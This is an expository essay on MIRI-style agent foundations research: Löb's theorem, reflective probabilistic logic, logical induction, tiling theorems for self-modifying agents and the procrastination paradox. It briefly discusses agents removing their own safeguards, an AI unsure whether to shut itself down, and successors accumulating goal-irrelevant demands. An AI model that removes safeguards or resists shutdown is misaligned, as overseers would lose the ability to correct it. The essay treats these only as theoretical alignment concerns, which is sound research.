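An agent can also act on probabilities, including probabilities for mathematical claims it cannot prove. Wei Dai suggested this in 2012 in the comments on *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, after offering UDT1.1 as a quining solution. His example was an AI deciding whether to look for a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard hard computing problem. Such an algorithm exists only if P = NP, which nobody has proved or refuted. An agent that needs a proof that the search is worthwhile cannot justify searching, but an agent with a sensible probability for P = NP can weigh the possible gain against the effort. Wei Dai asked why this agent could not also build an AI whose proof system it cannot prove sound, weighing the system's power against the risk of inconsistency as a person would.

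Löb's theorem limits only what a theory can prove, so an agent could be 99% confident that PA(7) is sound and accept AI(7) for that reason. Unlike AI(7), which acts on proofs, this agent acts on probabilities, so it needs some confidence in its own probabilities to accept a successor built like itself.

Yudkowsky replied that he could not picture how calling a result "uncertain" would make the difficulty go away, and asked for a sketch. Wei Dai had none, but he saw no reason why a system that assigns probabilities should have an equivalent of Löb's theorem. Fallenstein recalled that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already looked for a probabilistic solution without finding one. Fallenstein also expected the self-reference problems to return in another form once somebody had a concrete proposal, and preferred to work with proofs because it was at least clear how to think about them. Wei Dai would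 have put logical uncertainty first if he had not worried that publishing such work might speed up AI in general and not only safe AI.

### Knowing one's own probabilities

A concrete proposal came out of MIRI's November 2012 workshop. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a draft by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz. The draft starts from Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that no consistent theory containing arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences. Christiano proposed giving the theory a symbol for its own probabilities instead.

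Let Pr(φ) be the probability that an agent actually assigns to the sentence φ, and let P('φ') be the expression in the agent's own language that refers to this probability. The agent's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability and give every theorem probability 1. The reflection principle is that, for all fractions a and b:

If a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

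Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.62 to "the valve is safe". It is then certain that this probability lies between 0.61 and 0.63, between 0.619 and 0.621, and so on for every open interval containing 0.62. The principle does not require it to be certain that the probability is exactly 0.62.

Certainty about exact probabilities would lead to a contradiction. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, his post about the draft, Yudkowsky illustrates this with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." The diagonal lemma provides such a sentence, W, equivalent to P('W') < 0.3.

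- If Pr(W) were below 0.3, the agent would be certain that P('W') < 0.3. This is equivalent to W, so Pr(W) would be 1.
- If Pr(W) were above 0.3, the agent would be certain that P('W') > 0.3. This makes W false, so Pr(W) would be 0.
- So Pr(W) is exactly 0.3. If the agent were certain of this value, it would be certain that W is false, and Pr(W) would again be 0.

The reflection principle avoids the last contradiction because it makes the agent certain only that its probability for W lies within intervals around 0.3. For example, the agent is certain that this probability is above 0.2999 and below 0.30001. It assigns a probability of 0.3 to the claim that its probability for W is below 0.3, because that claim is equivalent to W.

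One commenter found that the draft's main theorem, as printed, covered only sentences without the symbol P, and that an agent using only the probabilities 0 and 1 would satisfy it trivially. The mistake was in the statement of the theorem, since the proof covered all sentences, and W shows that 0 and 1 are not enough.

### Why no agent followed in 2013

The draft proves that coherent probabilities satisfying the principle exist. Each coherent assignment Pr has a corresponding set, made up of the coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every true statement that Pr's value for some sentence lies in a given open interval. The aim is to find a Pr that belongs to its own set, because it then gives probability 1 to every such statement about its own values.

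The sentence W shows how this works. If Pr(W) is 0.2, every assignment in the set gives probability 1 to P('W') < 0.3, and therefore to W. If Pr(W) is 0.6, every assignment gives W probability 0. A rule that returned a single number would jump from 1 to 0 at 0.3 and never return the number it started from. But if Pr(W) is exactly 0.3, the assignments only have to give probability 1 to statements that P('W') lies in an interval around 0.3, so they can give W any probability from 0 to 1, including 0.3. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which applies to rules that return sets of this kind, guarantees an assignment that works for all sentences at once.

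No program can calculate these probabilities, even to within a quarter. A program that did would give high values to everything PA proves and low values to everything PA refutes, and logicians have shown that no program can separate these two groups of sentences.

Yudkowsky therefore did not claim to have removed the Löbian obstacle. He wanted a version that a program could compute, and a step-by-step account of a self-modifying agent using it. According to his post, the group spent the workshop showing that successive versions of Christiano's idea either failed or did not yield a self-modifying AI, and reached the published version a day after the workshop should have ended.

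A decision problem in the comments shows that the reflection principle puts almost no limit on what an agent believes about the results of actions it is sure it won't take. Let G be a sentence equivalent to P('G') < 0.1, so that Pr(G) = 0.1 by the same reasoning as for W. Action A yields 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, while action B always yields 5. A is worth 9 on average, so the agent should choose it. But the principle also allows an agent to be certain that it will choose B, and to consider G more likely than not conditional on choosing A. That makes A worth less than 5 by the agent's estimate, so it chooses B, as it expected. When an agent considers changing its own code, most possible rewrites are actions it is sure it won't take.

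### Why the agent cannot believe the principle

A later post, *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, came out of work with Christiano and Fallenstein and proves a theorem in which the self-reference problem returns. Let R be the sentence "my probabilities are coherent and satisfy the reflection principle for every sentence". An agent whose probabilities satisfy the principle must give R probability zero.

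To see why, let V be a sentence that is false exactly when R is true and P('V') = 1.

1. Suppose R is true and P('V') is less than 1. By R, the agent is certain that P('V') is less than 1. This implies V, so the agent is certain of V too, and P('V') = 1 after all.
2. So if R is true, P('V') = 1, which makes V false. If R is false, V is true by definition. V is therefore equivalent to "not R".
3. Suppose the agent gives R a probability of 0.1. It then gives V a probability of 0.9.
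4. By step 2, R implies that P('V') = 1, so the agent gives at least 0.1 to "P('V') = 1". But it assigns 0.9 to V, so by the reflection principle it is certain that P('V') lies between 0.89 and 0.91. This is a contradiction, and the same argument works for any positive probability in place of 0.1.

The agent is right about its own probability for each sentence, to any desired precision, but assigns zero probability to the general claim that it is right about all of them. An agent reasoning about a successor built like itself needs a general claim, because it does not know which sentences the successor will consider. Fallenstein's 2012 expectation was correct for this system. Commenters discussed weakening R to allow small errors. One remembered a proof by Christiano that even this fails if the permitted error is small enough, but not its details.

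### Logical induction

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues found a computable alternative called logical induction. It revises an old argument that beliefs should follow the laws of probability because anyone whose beliefs break these laws will accept a set of bets on which they are certain to lose. The argument assumes that the bookmaker offering the bets knows no more than the person accepting them. This is hard to ensure for mathematical claims, because someone who knows the axioms may not yet have worked out what follows from them.

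A logical inductor is a program that each day assigns probabilities to a growing list of sentences and treats these probabilities as prices. It sets them so that no trader following a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the inductor kept underpricing a recognisable series of provable sentences, such a trader could buy them all and profit without limit. The inductor therefore learns to price them near 1, often long before anyone could have found the proofs.

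The same argument gives the inductor a kind of trust in its own later prices. Suppose it assigns a 60% chance to pricing "the valve is safe" at 0.9 next week and a 40% chance to pricing it at 0.2. Its price today should be close to 0.62, the weighted average of the two. If today's prices kept differing from the expected later ones, a trader could buy at the lower price and sell at the higher.

All of this holds only in the limit. The differences shrink towards zero as the days pass, but may be large on any particular day, and the earliest prices can be almost anything. The result about R does not apply because it concerns probabilities that satisfy the reflection principle exactly.

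### Two attempts with logical inductors

Abram Demski, a former MIRI researcher, mentions a limited tiling result for logical inductors in his 2024 post *seeking collaborators* and credits it to "Sam", presumably the mathematician Sam Eisenstat. A forum contributor called Diffractor wrote up the result and listed its obstacles.

In this result, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, 0 and 1, and a known function assigns a utility to the infinite sequence of actions. At each step the agent takes the action with the higher expected utility, assuming it will keep choosing by the same rule. It could instead let another program make its next few choices, but in the limit it expects no gain from doing so for any fixed number of steps.

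This requires the agent's estimate for "I take whichever action I take" to approach its estimate for the action it does take. The two estimates must also agree in imagined histories where its last few actions were different. For ten changed actions, there are 1,024 such histories. If the number of changed actions grew with time, new histories would keep appearing, and the estimates might never settle in all of them.

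The other program must also be simple enough for the agent to work out its actions in advance, so it can't respond to its surroundings or to the agent's prices. The result therefore doesn't cover the case the Vingean principle was meant for. Long chains of trust are also a problem, because small doubts about each later self can add up. Diffractor compares this to a swimmer who is sure that anyone who kept swimming would reach a distant island, but who stays on the beach because of a slight doubt, for each stroke, about whether they would keep going.

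Diffractor tried a different argument in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*. Each agent now outputs an action together with the program that will choose next, and it picks the pair with the highest expected utility. The question is whether such a maximiser would ever prefer a successor that is not a maximiser. Diffractor makes four assumptions:

- The expected utility of "I take an action" equals that of the action the agent will in fact take.
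- The environment is fair. Learning that it was this agent that chose an action does not change what the action is worth.
- The next maximiser can work out what any rival program would do in its place, and can therefore copy it.
- The agent trusts its successor's estimates, even on the supposition that the successor takes a particular action.

The first assumption fails for agents that calculate what each action would have earned if everything else had stayed the same. Suppose such an agent plays a coin-guessing game against an opponent who always predicts its choice correctly. After many losses, it values heads and tails at 0.5 each, because the choice it didn't make would always have won, but it values "I make a choice" at 0. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the prediction values all three at 0.

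Diffractor explains why an agent needs to copy another program's moves by describing an environment that rewards a dance. The agent half remembers the steps, and another program can perform them perfectly. Giving control to that program is then worth more than any particular move the agent could make itself. But if the agent can compute the program's next move, it can make that move and keep control.

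Under these assumptions, the present agent can't rate any rival program above a maximiser as its successor. When the maximiser chooses, it can see which action and further successor the rival would pick. It could pick the same pair, so the pair it does pick is at least as good by its own estimate. The present agent trusts that estimate, and fairness ensures that the pair is worth no less for coming from a maximiser.

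The argument improves on Sam's result because it doesn't require the present agent to foresee what its successor will do. It fails for actual logical inductors for two reasons. First, it requires exact equalities, and inductors provide only approximate ones that improve with time. Second, it requires an agent that always takes the action it considers best. Such an agent never tries the other actions, so its estimates for them can become nonsensical or self-fulfilling. The usual remedy is to make the agent take a random action from time to time, but then it doesn't always choose the best pair, and the comparison with the rival no longer holds.

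The fourth assumption is also doubtful. A commenter objected that a logical inductor never becomes certain of some true sentences, so the successor may still be unsure of what the agent is supposing. Diffractor answered that the supposition concerns only the successor's own action, which the successor will know by then, but later in the thread became less confident that this was enough.

### Trust as having no reason to interfere

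In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) instead say that one agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. The two may be the same agent at different times. Demski and colleagues study updateless agents, which choose the response they would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. They describe their proofs as sketches.

Demski and colleagues first consider UDT1.1, which chooses its whole map from observations to actions at once. They assume that the environment is fair, meaning that utility depends on what the agent does and not on how it came to do it. The agent can then get any behaviour it could reach by modifying itself by choosing the corresponding map instead, so UDT1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this unsatisfying because the agent settles every action in one calculation and never has to trust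 a later decision.

UDT 1.0, Wei Dai's earlier version, chooses its response to each observation separately, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks the agent twice to press a red or a green button, erases its memory in between and tells it each time whether this is the first or second request. The agent earns $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red the other time, pressing red has an expected value of $4 and pressing green $2, so it presses red. An agent in this position would choose to rewire itself to press green both times.

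A theorem for UDT 1.0 must therefore exclude such problems. Demski and colleagues first do this by assuming that if a whole map is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that map also looks at least as good. The theorem then follows in a few lines, but they call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable" since the agent's only reason to trust itself is its belief that its decisions are good.

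The main theorem uses five narrower assumptions. A hypothetical valve controller makes one decision in the morning and another in the evening. In the morning it could rewire itself so that it is bound to shut the valve that evening.

| Assumption | What it means for the controller |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | Each rewiring fixes the response to one other observation, and that response is not a further rewiring. |
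| Fine-Grained Fairness | Rewiring itself to shut the valve is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewire itself and shutting the valve anyway. |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | Leaving the evening action to its own calculation of the best pair of actions looks at least as good as the best pair written out in full. |
| Action Coordination | It is certain that the best evening action, judged alone, is also the evening part of the best pair. |
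| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | It is certain that in the evening it will take the action with the highest expected utility, whatever that is. |

Utilities here run from 0 to 1. Suppose the best pair of actions without any rewiring is worth 0.90.

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the rewiring is worth the same as an ordinary pair of actions, so it is worth at most 0.90.
2. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the controller expects at least 0.90 from acting well in the morning and leaving the evening to its calculation of the best pair.
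3. By Action Coordination, that calculation selects the action that looks best in the evening anyway.
4. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, this is the action that the controller will take. The rewiring therefore gains nothing.

The controller never works out which action it will take in the evening, so the argument satisfies the Vingean principle. But the controller must know how good that action will be, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing the value of your next chess move before you know the move. They consider this almost a violation of the principle. The controller must also have estimates of its own estimates, and the 2013 draft shows how delicate these second-level estimates are.

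A tiling theorem for agents with limited computing power would need something like logical induction, which does not yet combine well with updateless decision theory. An updateless agent always acts on its earliest beliefs, but a logical inductor's earliest beliefs are almost arbitrary. The agent also needs probabilities for the belief states it might later be in, and a full description of such a state is far longer than any sentence the inductor has assigned a probability to so far. Demski and colleagues describe a modification by Eisenstat that deals with the second problem, and they conjecture that a few more conditions would allow a tiling theorem.

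### What happens to errors

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines what happens to the theorem when the agent misjudges its later choice. If the controller expects only 0.87 from leaving the evening to its own calculation, though the best pair is worth 0.90, the assumption of Faith in Joint Argmax fails by 0.03. The proof uses it once and its other steps hold exactly, so rewiring can look at most 0.03 better than the best ordinary action.

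Errors in the last two assumptions add to this one, and no step multiplies an earlier error. The two added errors depend on how likely the controller thinks it is that its two calculations disagree, or that it will not take the action that is really best. If the three errors are 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, the rewiring can look better by at most 0.05.

A fixed error of 0.05 could still be enough to make the controller rewire itself. The note therefore places the agent in a repeated problem in which the true average rewards stay the same, and argues that the average error over all rounds falls to zero. This still allows large errors in individual rounds, and one is enough to do lasting damage if it causes a permanent rewiring. For example, an agent that made the largest possible error in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would have an average error of only 0.001 after a million rounds, even though it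 made the largest possible error in round 1,000,000.

The agent also has to learn how good each pair of actions is. In one version of the result, its two choices must be statistically independent. In another, the agent commits itself to trying every pair of ordinary actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently, including the pairs that flood the building. It doesn't have to try any permanent rewiring, since by Fine-Grained Fairness it learns just as much from pretending to rewire itself.

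### A different question

Demski has given up on the Löbian approach. In a reply under *seeking collaborators*, he writes that probabilistic results seem strong enough and need "much less suspicious-looking solutions". He also thinks it is better to prove safety properties of the system as a whole than to try to prove every action safe. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents.

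These theorems avoid the obstacle largely because they change what the agent needs a reason to do. In Quirrell's game, AI(7) takes its winnings unless it finds a reason to hand over control, whereas Demski's agent lets its later decisions stand unless it finds a reason to interfere with them. This change suits the worry that an AI might remove its own safeguards. However, the theorems show only that the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself, so they do not rule out an agent that is indifferent between keeping a safeguard and removing it.

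Yudkowsky wanted an agent to be able to approve a successor smarter than itself, but in Demski's main theorem a modification only fixes one response in advance. *Tiling Without Omniscience* keeps this restriction, and its proof also relies on the agent using the same set of prices before and after the change. A successor with its own logical inductor would have its own prices, and the note leaves open how the first agent should value choices based on them.

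## What changes when the agent has goals, sensors and time to delay

The programs in Quirrell's game and the chocolate game can do little except choose successors. The agents in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper have a goal in the world, and building a successor is one of many things they can do to reach it. A single rule covers all their actions, which meets Yudkowsky's objection to the quining approaches. He later wrote that he was surprised and impressed when Fallenstein's theory with K carried over from the game to these agents.

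### The goal-or-default rule

Let G be the sentence that the agent's goal is achieved, and let Default be the sentence that nothing of importance happens. With M(b) again meaning that the agent makes move b, the rule is:

The agent makes move b only if its theory proves M(b) → (Default or G).

In an example from the paper, the goal is for two registers to hold numbers that add up to 8 and multiply to 12. Only 2 and 6 do this. Suppose agent 1 fills the first register and builds agent 2, which may fill the second. The registers start empty and have no effect on anything until both are full, so an empty second register counts as the default. Agent 1 considers writing 2 and building an agent 2 that follows the same rule:

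1. Agent 2 writes a number only if the theory proves that writing it leads to Default or G. This follows from reading agent 2's code.
2. If the theory proves this, it is true.
3. So if agent 2 writes a number, the result is Default or G.
4. If agent 2 writes nothing, the result is Default.
5. Building agent 2 therefore leads to Default or G, and the rule permits it.

Löb's theorem threatens only the second step, which the paper justifies with Herreshoff's chain or with K. The number 6 does not appear in the argument, so the argument satisfies the Vingean principle.

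The fourth step shows why the rule needs a default. If the rule required a proof of G alone, agent 1 would have to show that agent 2 will find its proof about the number 6 and write it down. But agent 2's code shows only that it writes nothing without a proof, and its search might run out of time before it finds one. Agent 1 could find out by running the search itself, but not if agent 2 is much faster than it is. With the default, agent 1 can approve a successor that it knows will write nothing without a proof, even if it doesn't know that the successor will find one.

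The rule also permits agent 1 to write 3, because all five steps work with 3 in place of 2. No second number works with 3, since the right sum would require 5 and the right product would require 4. Agent 2 would find no proof, the second register would stay empty, and the result would be Default. The rule therefore gives agent 1 no reason to prefer 2, which can lead to success.

### Shutting down, and collecting barnacles

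Wei Dai asked whether Fallenstein's theory solved a related problem he had described earlier, in which an AI cannot decide whether to shut itself down. Shutting down brings about the default, so the goal-or-default rule always permits it. Wei Dai thought this gave the agent "an even more immediate reason" to have trouble deciding.

Yudkowsky replied that a rule that permits shutdown differs from an agent whose distrust of itself requires shutdown. The theory with K removes the distrust of successors, and he said that work on the agent's trust in its own reasoning was continuing. His distinction is correct, but it does not answer Wei Dai's point about permission. The rule only sorts moves into permitted and forbidden ones, so an agent that may either shut down or pursue its goal needs something else to choose between them.

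Successors can also acquire what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call barnacles, which are extra demands that don't help achieve the goal. Suppose agent 2 writes a number only if it has the proof the rule requires and has also proved that the number is odd. Agent 1's argument still works, because agent 2 still writes nothing without the required proof. But agent 2 can no longer achieve the goal, because 2 and 6 are both even.

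A successor with a barnacle may still be able to act. For example, a valve controller might open the valve only when it can prove both that opening it is safe and that doing so will ring a bell in the next building. Its parent can approve it, and it can approve a successor with the same demand plus another. Over many generations, the agents could come to spend most of their effort on ringing bells, or find fewer and fewer actions that satisfy every demand, even though none of them broke the rule.

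A commenter on the paper hoped that an agent that chooses by consequences would take later generations into account, since what they do is also a consequence of building the first successor. Such an agent could foresee that a line of ever weaker theories will run out, and design something better. The commenter called that better design a mystery. The goal-or-default rule gives the agent no reason to look for it, because a line that runs out stops acting, which is the default.

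### Successors that learn new facts

So far, agent 1 and agent 2 have had the same information. Now suppose agent 2 controls a valve and has a pressure gauge. When the gauge reads high, agent 2 adds "the pressure is high" to its axioms and proves from the enlarged theory that opening the valve leads to Default or G.

Agent 1's argument then fails at the second step. Its axioms let it rely on proofs in a particular theory T, but agent 2's proof is in T plus a sentence that agent 1 did not know when it built agent 2. Agent 1 cannot trust proofs in T plus an arbitrary sentence, because a false sentence might support a proof that flooding the building is safe.

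The first of the paper's two repairs puts the reading into the acceptance rule:

After reading s, the agent makes move b only if T proves "if the reading is s and the agent makes move b, then Default or G".

This doesn't limit what agent 2 can prove, since any proof from T and the reading s can be turned into a proof in T of a sentence that begins "if the reading is s". Agent 1 can now argue as before, and a single argument covers all readings. Whatever agent 2 reads and does, T proves the matching conditional, which is true by the trust axiom. Since the reading occurred and agent 2 made the move, the result is Default or G.

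The drawback is that agent 2 can learn only from readings in a form that the rule provides for. If it notices in a thousand readings that valves of a certain make stick in cold weather, it cannot use this as a premise unless T proves it from those readings. Later agents must also carry their predecessors' readings along to use what those agents learned.

The second repair is more flexible because agent 1 does not need to know which axioms agent 2 will adopt or what form they will take. Set theory can define what it means for a sentence to be true in any structure that is a set. Agent 1 can therefore reason about a structure that represents the world, and require agent 2 to adopt only axioms that are true in it. Set theory also proves that deduction preserves truth in a structure, so agent 1 can conclude that everything agent 2 deduces will be true there.

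But agent 2 has to approve agent 3 in the same way, so agent 2 must also reason about structures, and its axioms must include a set theory. Agent 1's structure then has to make those axioms true. If agent 1 can prove that such a structure exists, it has proved agent 2's set theory consistent, so by Gödel's theorem agent 1's set theory must be stronger than agent 2's.

For example, ZFC plus the existence of one strongly inaccessible cardinal proves that ZFC has a model, and ZFC plus two such cardinals proves that the theory with one has a model. An agent that assumes seven of these cardinals can build an agent that assumes six, and so on, like the programs AI(n). Fallenstein and Kumar assumed their infinite hierarchy of large cardinals to get round the same difficulty.

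### From goals to expected utility

Barnacles and needless shutdowns arise because the rule does not compare good outcomes with better ones. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff end their paper with an extension to probabilities and expected utility, which they call very crude. They leave open what basic decision criterion a self-modifying agent should use when it works with probabilities.

Part of the difficulty is that new evidence can lower a probability, whereas a proof stays valid. Agent 1 might think the valve has an 80% chance of holding, and agent 2 might lower that to 20% after inspecting a crack. Agent 1 has to approve in advance whatever agent 2 does with its revised estimates, including revisions that come from better mathematics rather than new sensor readings.

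It is also unclear what the agent should require of a move. It cannot insist on the best move, because no real agent can find it except in trivial situations. If it accepts any move above a fixed level of expected utility, a successor can keep its defects as long as it stays above that level. A third option is to keep a default plan and depart from it only for a move that is provably at least as good.

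Fallenstein and Soares worked out the third option. They start from a model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring that treats the agent as part of its environment, so that a future version of the agent is one more thing in the world whose behaviour the agent has to predict. Their own agent makes one observation and chooses one action, which fixes both what the agent does outside and what program it will run next. It has three parts:

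- a fallback policy, which gives a default action for every observation and can be as simple as "do nothing";
- a suggester, which may be very clever but which the designers do not fully trust, and which proposes an action together with a proof;
- a verifier, which checks whether the proof shows that the action's expected utility is at least that of the fallback action.

The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the fallback action otherwise. It has a definition of expected utility in the language of set theory but never has to calculate its value. Like the goal-or-default rule, this design protects against harm but relies on another part, here the suggester, for success.

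Suppose the valve controller considers a rewrite. Its present fallback action has an expected utility of 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. After the rewrite, there is a 60% chance that the gauge will read low, a 30% chance that it will read high, and a 10% chance that something will damage the controller so that it no longer runs its program. The new program's fallback policy has an expected utility of 0.8 after a low reading and 0.6 after a high one, and the expected utility after damage is 0.5.

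1. If the new program always took its fallback action, the rewrite would be worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.71.
2. The new program departs from its fallback action only when it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good.
3. If those proofs are correct, the rewrite is worth at least 0.71.
4. This is more than 0.70, so the controller may make the rewrite.

The controller can take the familiar third step only if its theory supports trust in the new program's theory. Barnacles do less damage here, because a successor that refuses every suggestion still has to follow a fallback policy that its parent has checked. But they can still prevent the successor from doing any better than that policy.

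The choice of fallback can keep an agent from ever rewriting itself. Fallenstein and Soares point out that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is nearly the same design, except that its fallback is to go on running as a Gödel machine. To rewrite itself, it must prove that the rewrite is strictly better than going on. But it cannot prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the verifier could pass any suggestion, and the suggester might propose the best possible policy. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that any rewrite is better than staying as it is.

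### The procrastination paradox

All these designs require an agent to trust its successor more than Löb's theorem seems to allow. Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox shows that an agent with this much trust can put off a task forever, because at each step it expects that its successor will do the task.

An agent wants somebody to press a certain button at some time and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. It presses the button unless it can prove that a later press will happen anyway. It reasons as follows:

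1. Suppose I do nothing now. At the next step, I will either press the button or do nothing again.
2. If I press it then, the goal is achieved.
3. If I do nothing then, I will have found a proof that a still later press will happen. I trust my later proofs, so the goal is achieved in this case too.
4. Either way the goal is achieved, so I can do nothing now.

The same reasoning applies at every later step, so nobody ever presses the button. A commenter on a later post, *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, compared the mistake to an induction without a base case. Each agent's success depends on the next agent's, and no agent succeeds by pressing the button itself.

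The argument assumes very little about how the agent works. As Fallenstein and Soares note, it requires only that the agent trust its successor's reasoning enough, so a workaround that allows this trust may also lead to the paradox.

Herreshoff's chain does. Let agent n use the theory H(n), and press the button unless H(n) proves that some later agent will press it. Every theory in the chain proves that ZF is inconsistent, and this false belief is enough for the agents to put off the press for ever:

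1. H(n) proves that some number m codes a contradiction in ZF. It can check the numbers up to n, so it also proves that m is greater than n.
2. H(n) proves that H(m) is equivalent to PA, since the condition on H(m)'s extra axioms fails at m.
3. So H(n) proves that agent m will either press the button or have a PA proof that a later agent will.
4. H(n) trusts PA, so it concludes that some agent after agent n will press the button.

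Every agent n therefore does nothing. Each relies on some later agent m that will do the work, but no such agent exists.

Replacing Herreshoff's condition with a cleverer one cannot make such a chain sound. Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, presents a theorem to this effect by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, the Procrastination Theorem. Łełyk and Walsh found that, for sequences of theories that no program can list, whether a similar limit holds depends partly on how one specifies the sequence.

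### Probabilities do not prevent it

Demski and colleagues credit Armstrong with observing, also in 2013, that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and they think this suggests that tiling may be much simpler there. But an agent that escapes Löb's theorem can still procrastinate. According to Fallenstein and Soares, Christiano's probabilistic logic is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems.

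The post on reflective oracles gives a simpler version. A reflective oracle answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering at random in borderline cases. Each agent presses the button if the oracle assigns a probability below 1 to a later press, and otherwise it may do anything.

Suppose the oracle gave a probability below 1 to the claim that agent 5 or a later agent presses the button. The probability for agent 6 or a later agent can't be higher, so it would also be below 1. Agent 5 would then certainly press, which contradicts the supposition. The oracle must therefore assign probability 1, at every step, to a press still to come. As a result, no particular agent has to press, and the oracle can consistently report of each agent that it leaves the button alone, while also reporting that some agent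 presses it.

Readers of the post disagreed about whether this matters. One doubted that such endless deferral could happen in a real, finite setting. He also suggested that a person sees at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it, so a theory without this insight has not captured how people reason about infinite situations. He still found the paradox hard to take seriously, because so many systems of reasoning fail on infinite problems.

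The doubt is reasonable for buttons, and a line of agents with a known last member will complete the task. But an agent can do damage by delaying even if it eventually acts. By the four-step argument, it has no reason to act today or, if it has no deadline, on any later day.

### What resists, and at what price

Fallenstein's chain S(n) is sound, so the agents using it cannot all rely on a button press that never happens. But an agent using S(n) cannot trust S(n+1) on claims like "somebody will press the button at some time", so it cannot leave the press to a successor, even one that would carry it out.

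Fallenstein and Soares get round part of this limit with discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. Let a reward now count in full, a reward at the next step count half, then a quarter, and so on, so that all the weights add up to 2. The agent wants to know whether an action's total reward is at least the fallback's. This looks like a claim about infinitely many steps, but one can restate it as a claim that every pair of numbers T and T′ passes a finite check:

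The action's rewards up to step T, plus the most that later rewards could add, total at least as much as the fallback's rewards up to step T′.

If the action is worse, some pair of numbers will show it. With these weights, everything after step 8 can add at most 1/256, about 0.004. So if the action falls short of the fallback by 0.01, the rewards for steps 0 to 8 on each side are enough to show it. The restated claim is a Π₁ sentence, and each S(n) can trust S(n+1) on Π₁ sentences. This works only if the weights and utilities are computable fractions. Fallenstein and Soares sketch how an agent could then justify an indefinite series of rewrites, but they leave out some details.

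Discounting removes the paradox by changing the goal. A press now is worth 1 and a press at the next step is worth 1/2, so the agent has a reason to press at once. But the original agent did not care when the press came, and no discounted utility can express that. The post on reflective oracles leaves open whether we should want discounted utilities. Under discounting, there is always some length of time for which a wonderful civilisation that lasted that long and then died would be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely, and the post asks whether any such length exists.

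An agent that uses PPT.3, the theory with K, also presses the button if it delays only when it has an unconditional proof that a later copy will press it. All the later copies are the same, so if PPT.3 had such a proof, none of them would press and the theorem would be false, which the soundness of PPT.3 rules out. If the agent requires only that nothing go wrong within K steps, it can delay forever, because the goal has not definitely failed at any step. Kosoy's version with an oracle also loses the protection against endless delay.

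| Basis for trust | Can the press be put off for ever? | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ZFC alone | no | no general approval of successors that use ZFC |
| Ladder from level 7 down to ZFC | no, at most seven times | the line of rewrites ends |
| Herreshoff's chain H(n) | yes | every theory is unsound |
| Fallenstein's chain S(n) | no | trust covers only Π₁ claims |
| PPT.3, with an unconditional proof required | no | the agent cannot leave the press to a copy |
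| Christiano's probabilistic logic, reflective oracles | yes | certainty about a press that may never come |

The first row shows that the Löbian obstacle can be useful. In the button problem, pressing is the fallback action. An agent that uses ZFC cannot prove that its later self will make sure the button gets pressed, so it presses the button now. Fallenstein and Soares describe the obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. The same lack of self-trust stops the agent from approving a good rewrite, so a workaround can fail by giving an agent too much trust in its successors or too little.

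## Whether the barrier matters for self-improving systems that do not rely on proofs

In their 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not predict that the Löbian obstacle would prevent anyone from building AI or offer their formalism as a design for one. In the post announcing the paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky described its content as "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He acknowledged in the comments that people who can build a safe self-modifying AI might resolve the problem as a side effect of other work.

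Yudkowsky defended the research with an analogy to chess. Someone who can describe a program that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power is still far from building Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997, but someone who can't describe even that program is confused about chess and has no hope of building a limited one. He thought that stable self-modification might be similar, though he admitted that nobody could be certain. Deep Blue's search was recognisably a cut-down version of the perfect program's search, but his critics doubted that a real self-improving AI would be a cut-down version of an agent that acts on proofs.

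### Why an agent would want proofs

People revise their beliefs and habits without proving that the revisions are safe. A commenter on the announcement remarked that Löb's theorem has little bearing on people, and added that people cannot, or do not, change themselves very much. Yudkowsky's case for proof depends on how risks add up over many changes. If each rewrite has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining the agent's goals, the chance that the goals survive 10,000 rewrites is about 37%. Proofs from true axioms carry no such risk at any step. The axioms might be false, but all the rewrites share that single risk.

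He limited the argument to certain changes made early in an AI's development. These changes take place inside a computer chip, where events are predictable enough for proofs to apply, and they affect code that could do catastrophic damage, such as the code that represents the AI's goals.

In a forum debate, a researcher who had attended MIRI's workshops made a similar argument by asking a critic to imagine their own brain running as a computer program and trying to become superintelligent through billions of small changes to itself, while keeping its values. The researcher expected the program to either lose its values or stop early, because ordinary careful reasoning could not make it confident enough in each change. To keep the total risk of a billion independent changes below 1%, the risk of each would have to be below about 1 in 100 billion. The critic thought there was probably a way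 of reasoning that is closer to human reasoning, escapes Löb's theorem and is still safe enough. The researcher considered this possible but unlikely, and asked how anyone would find it.

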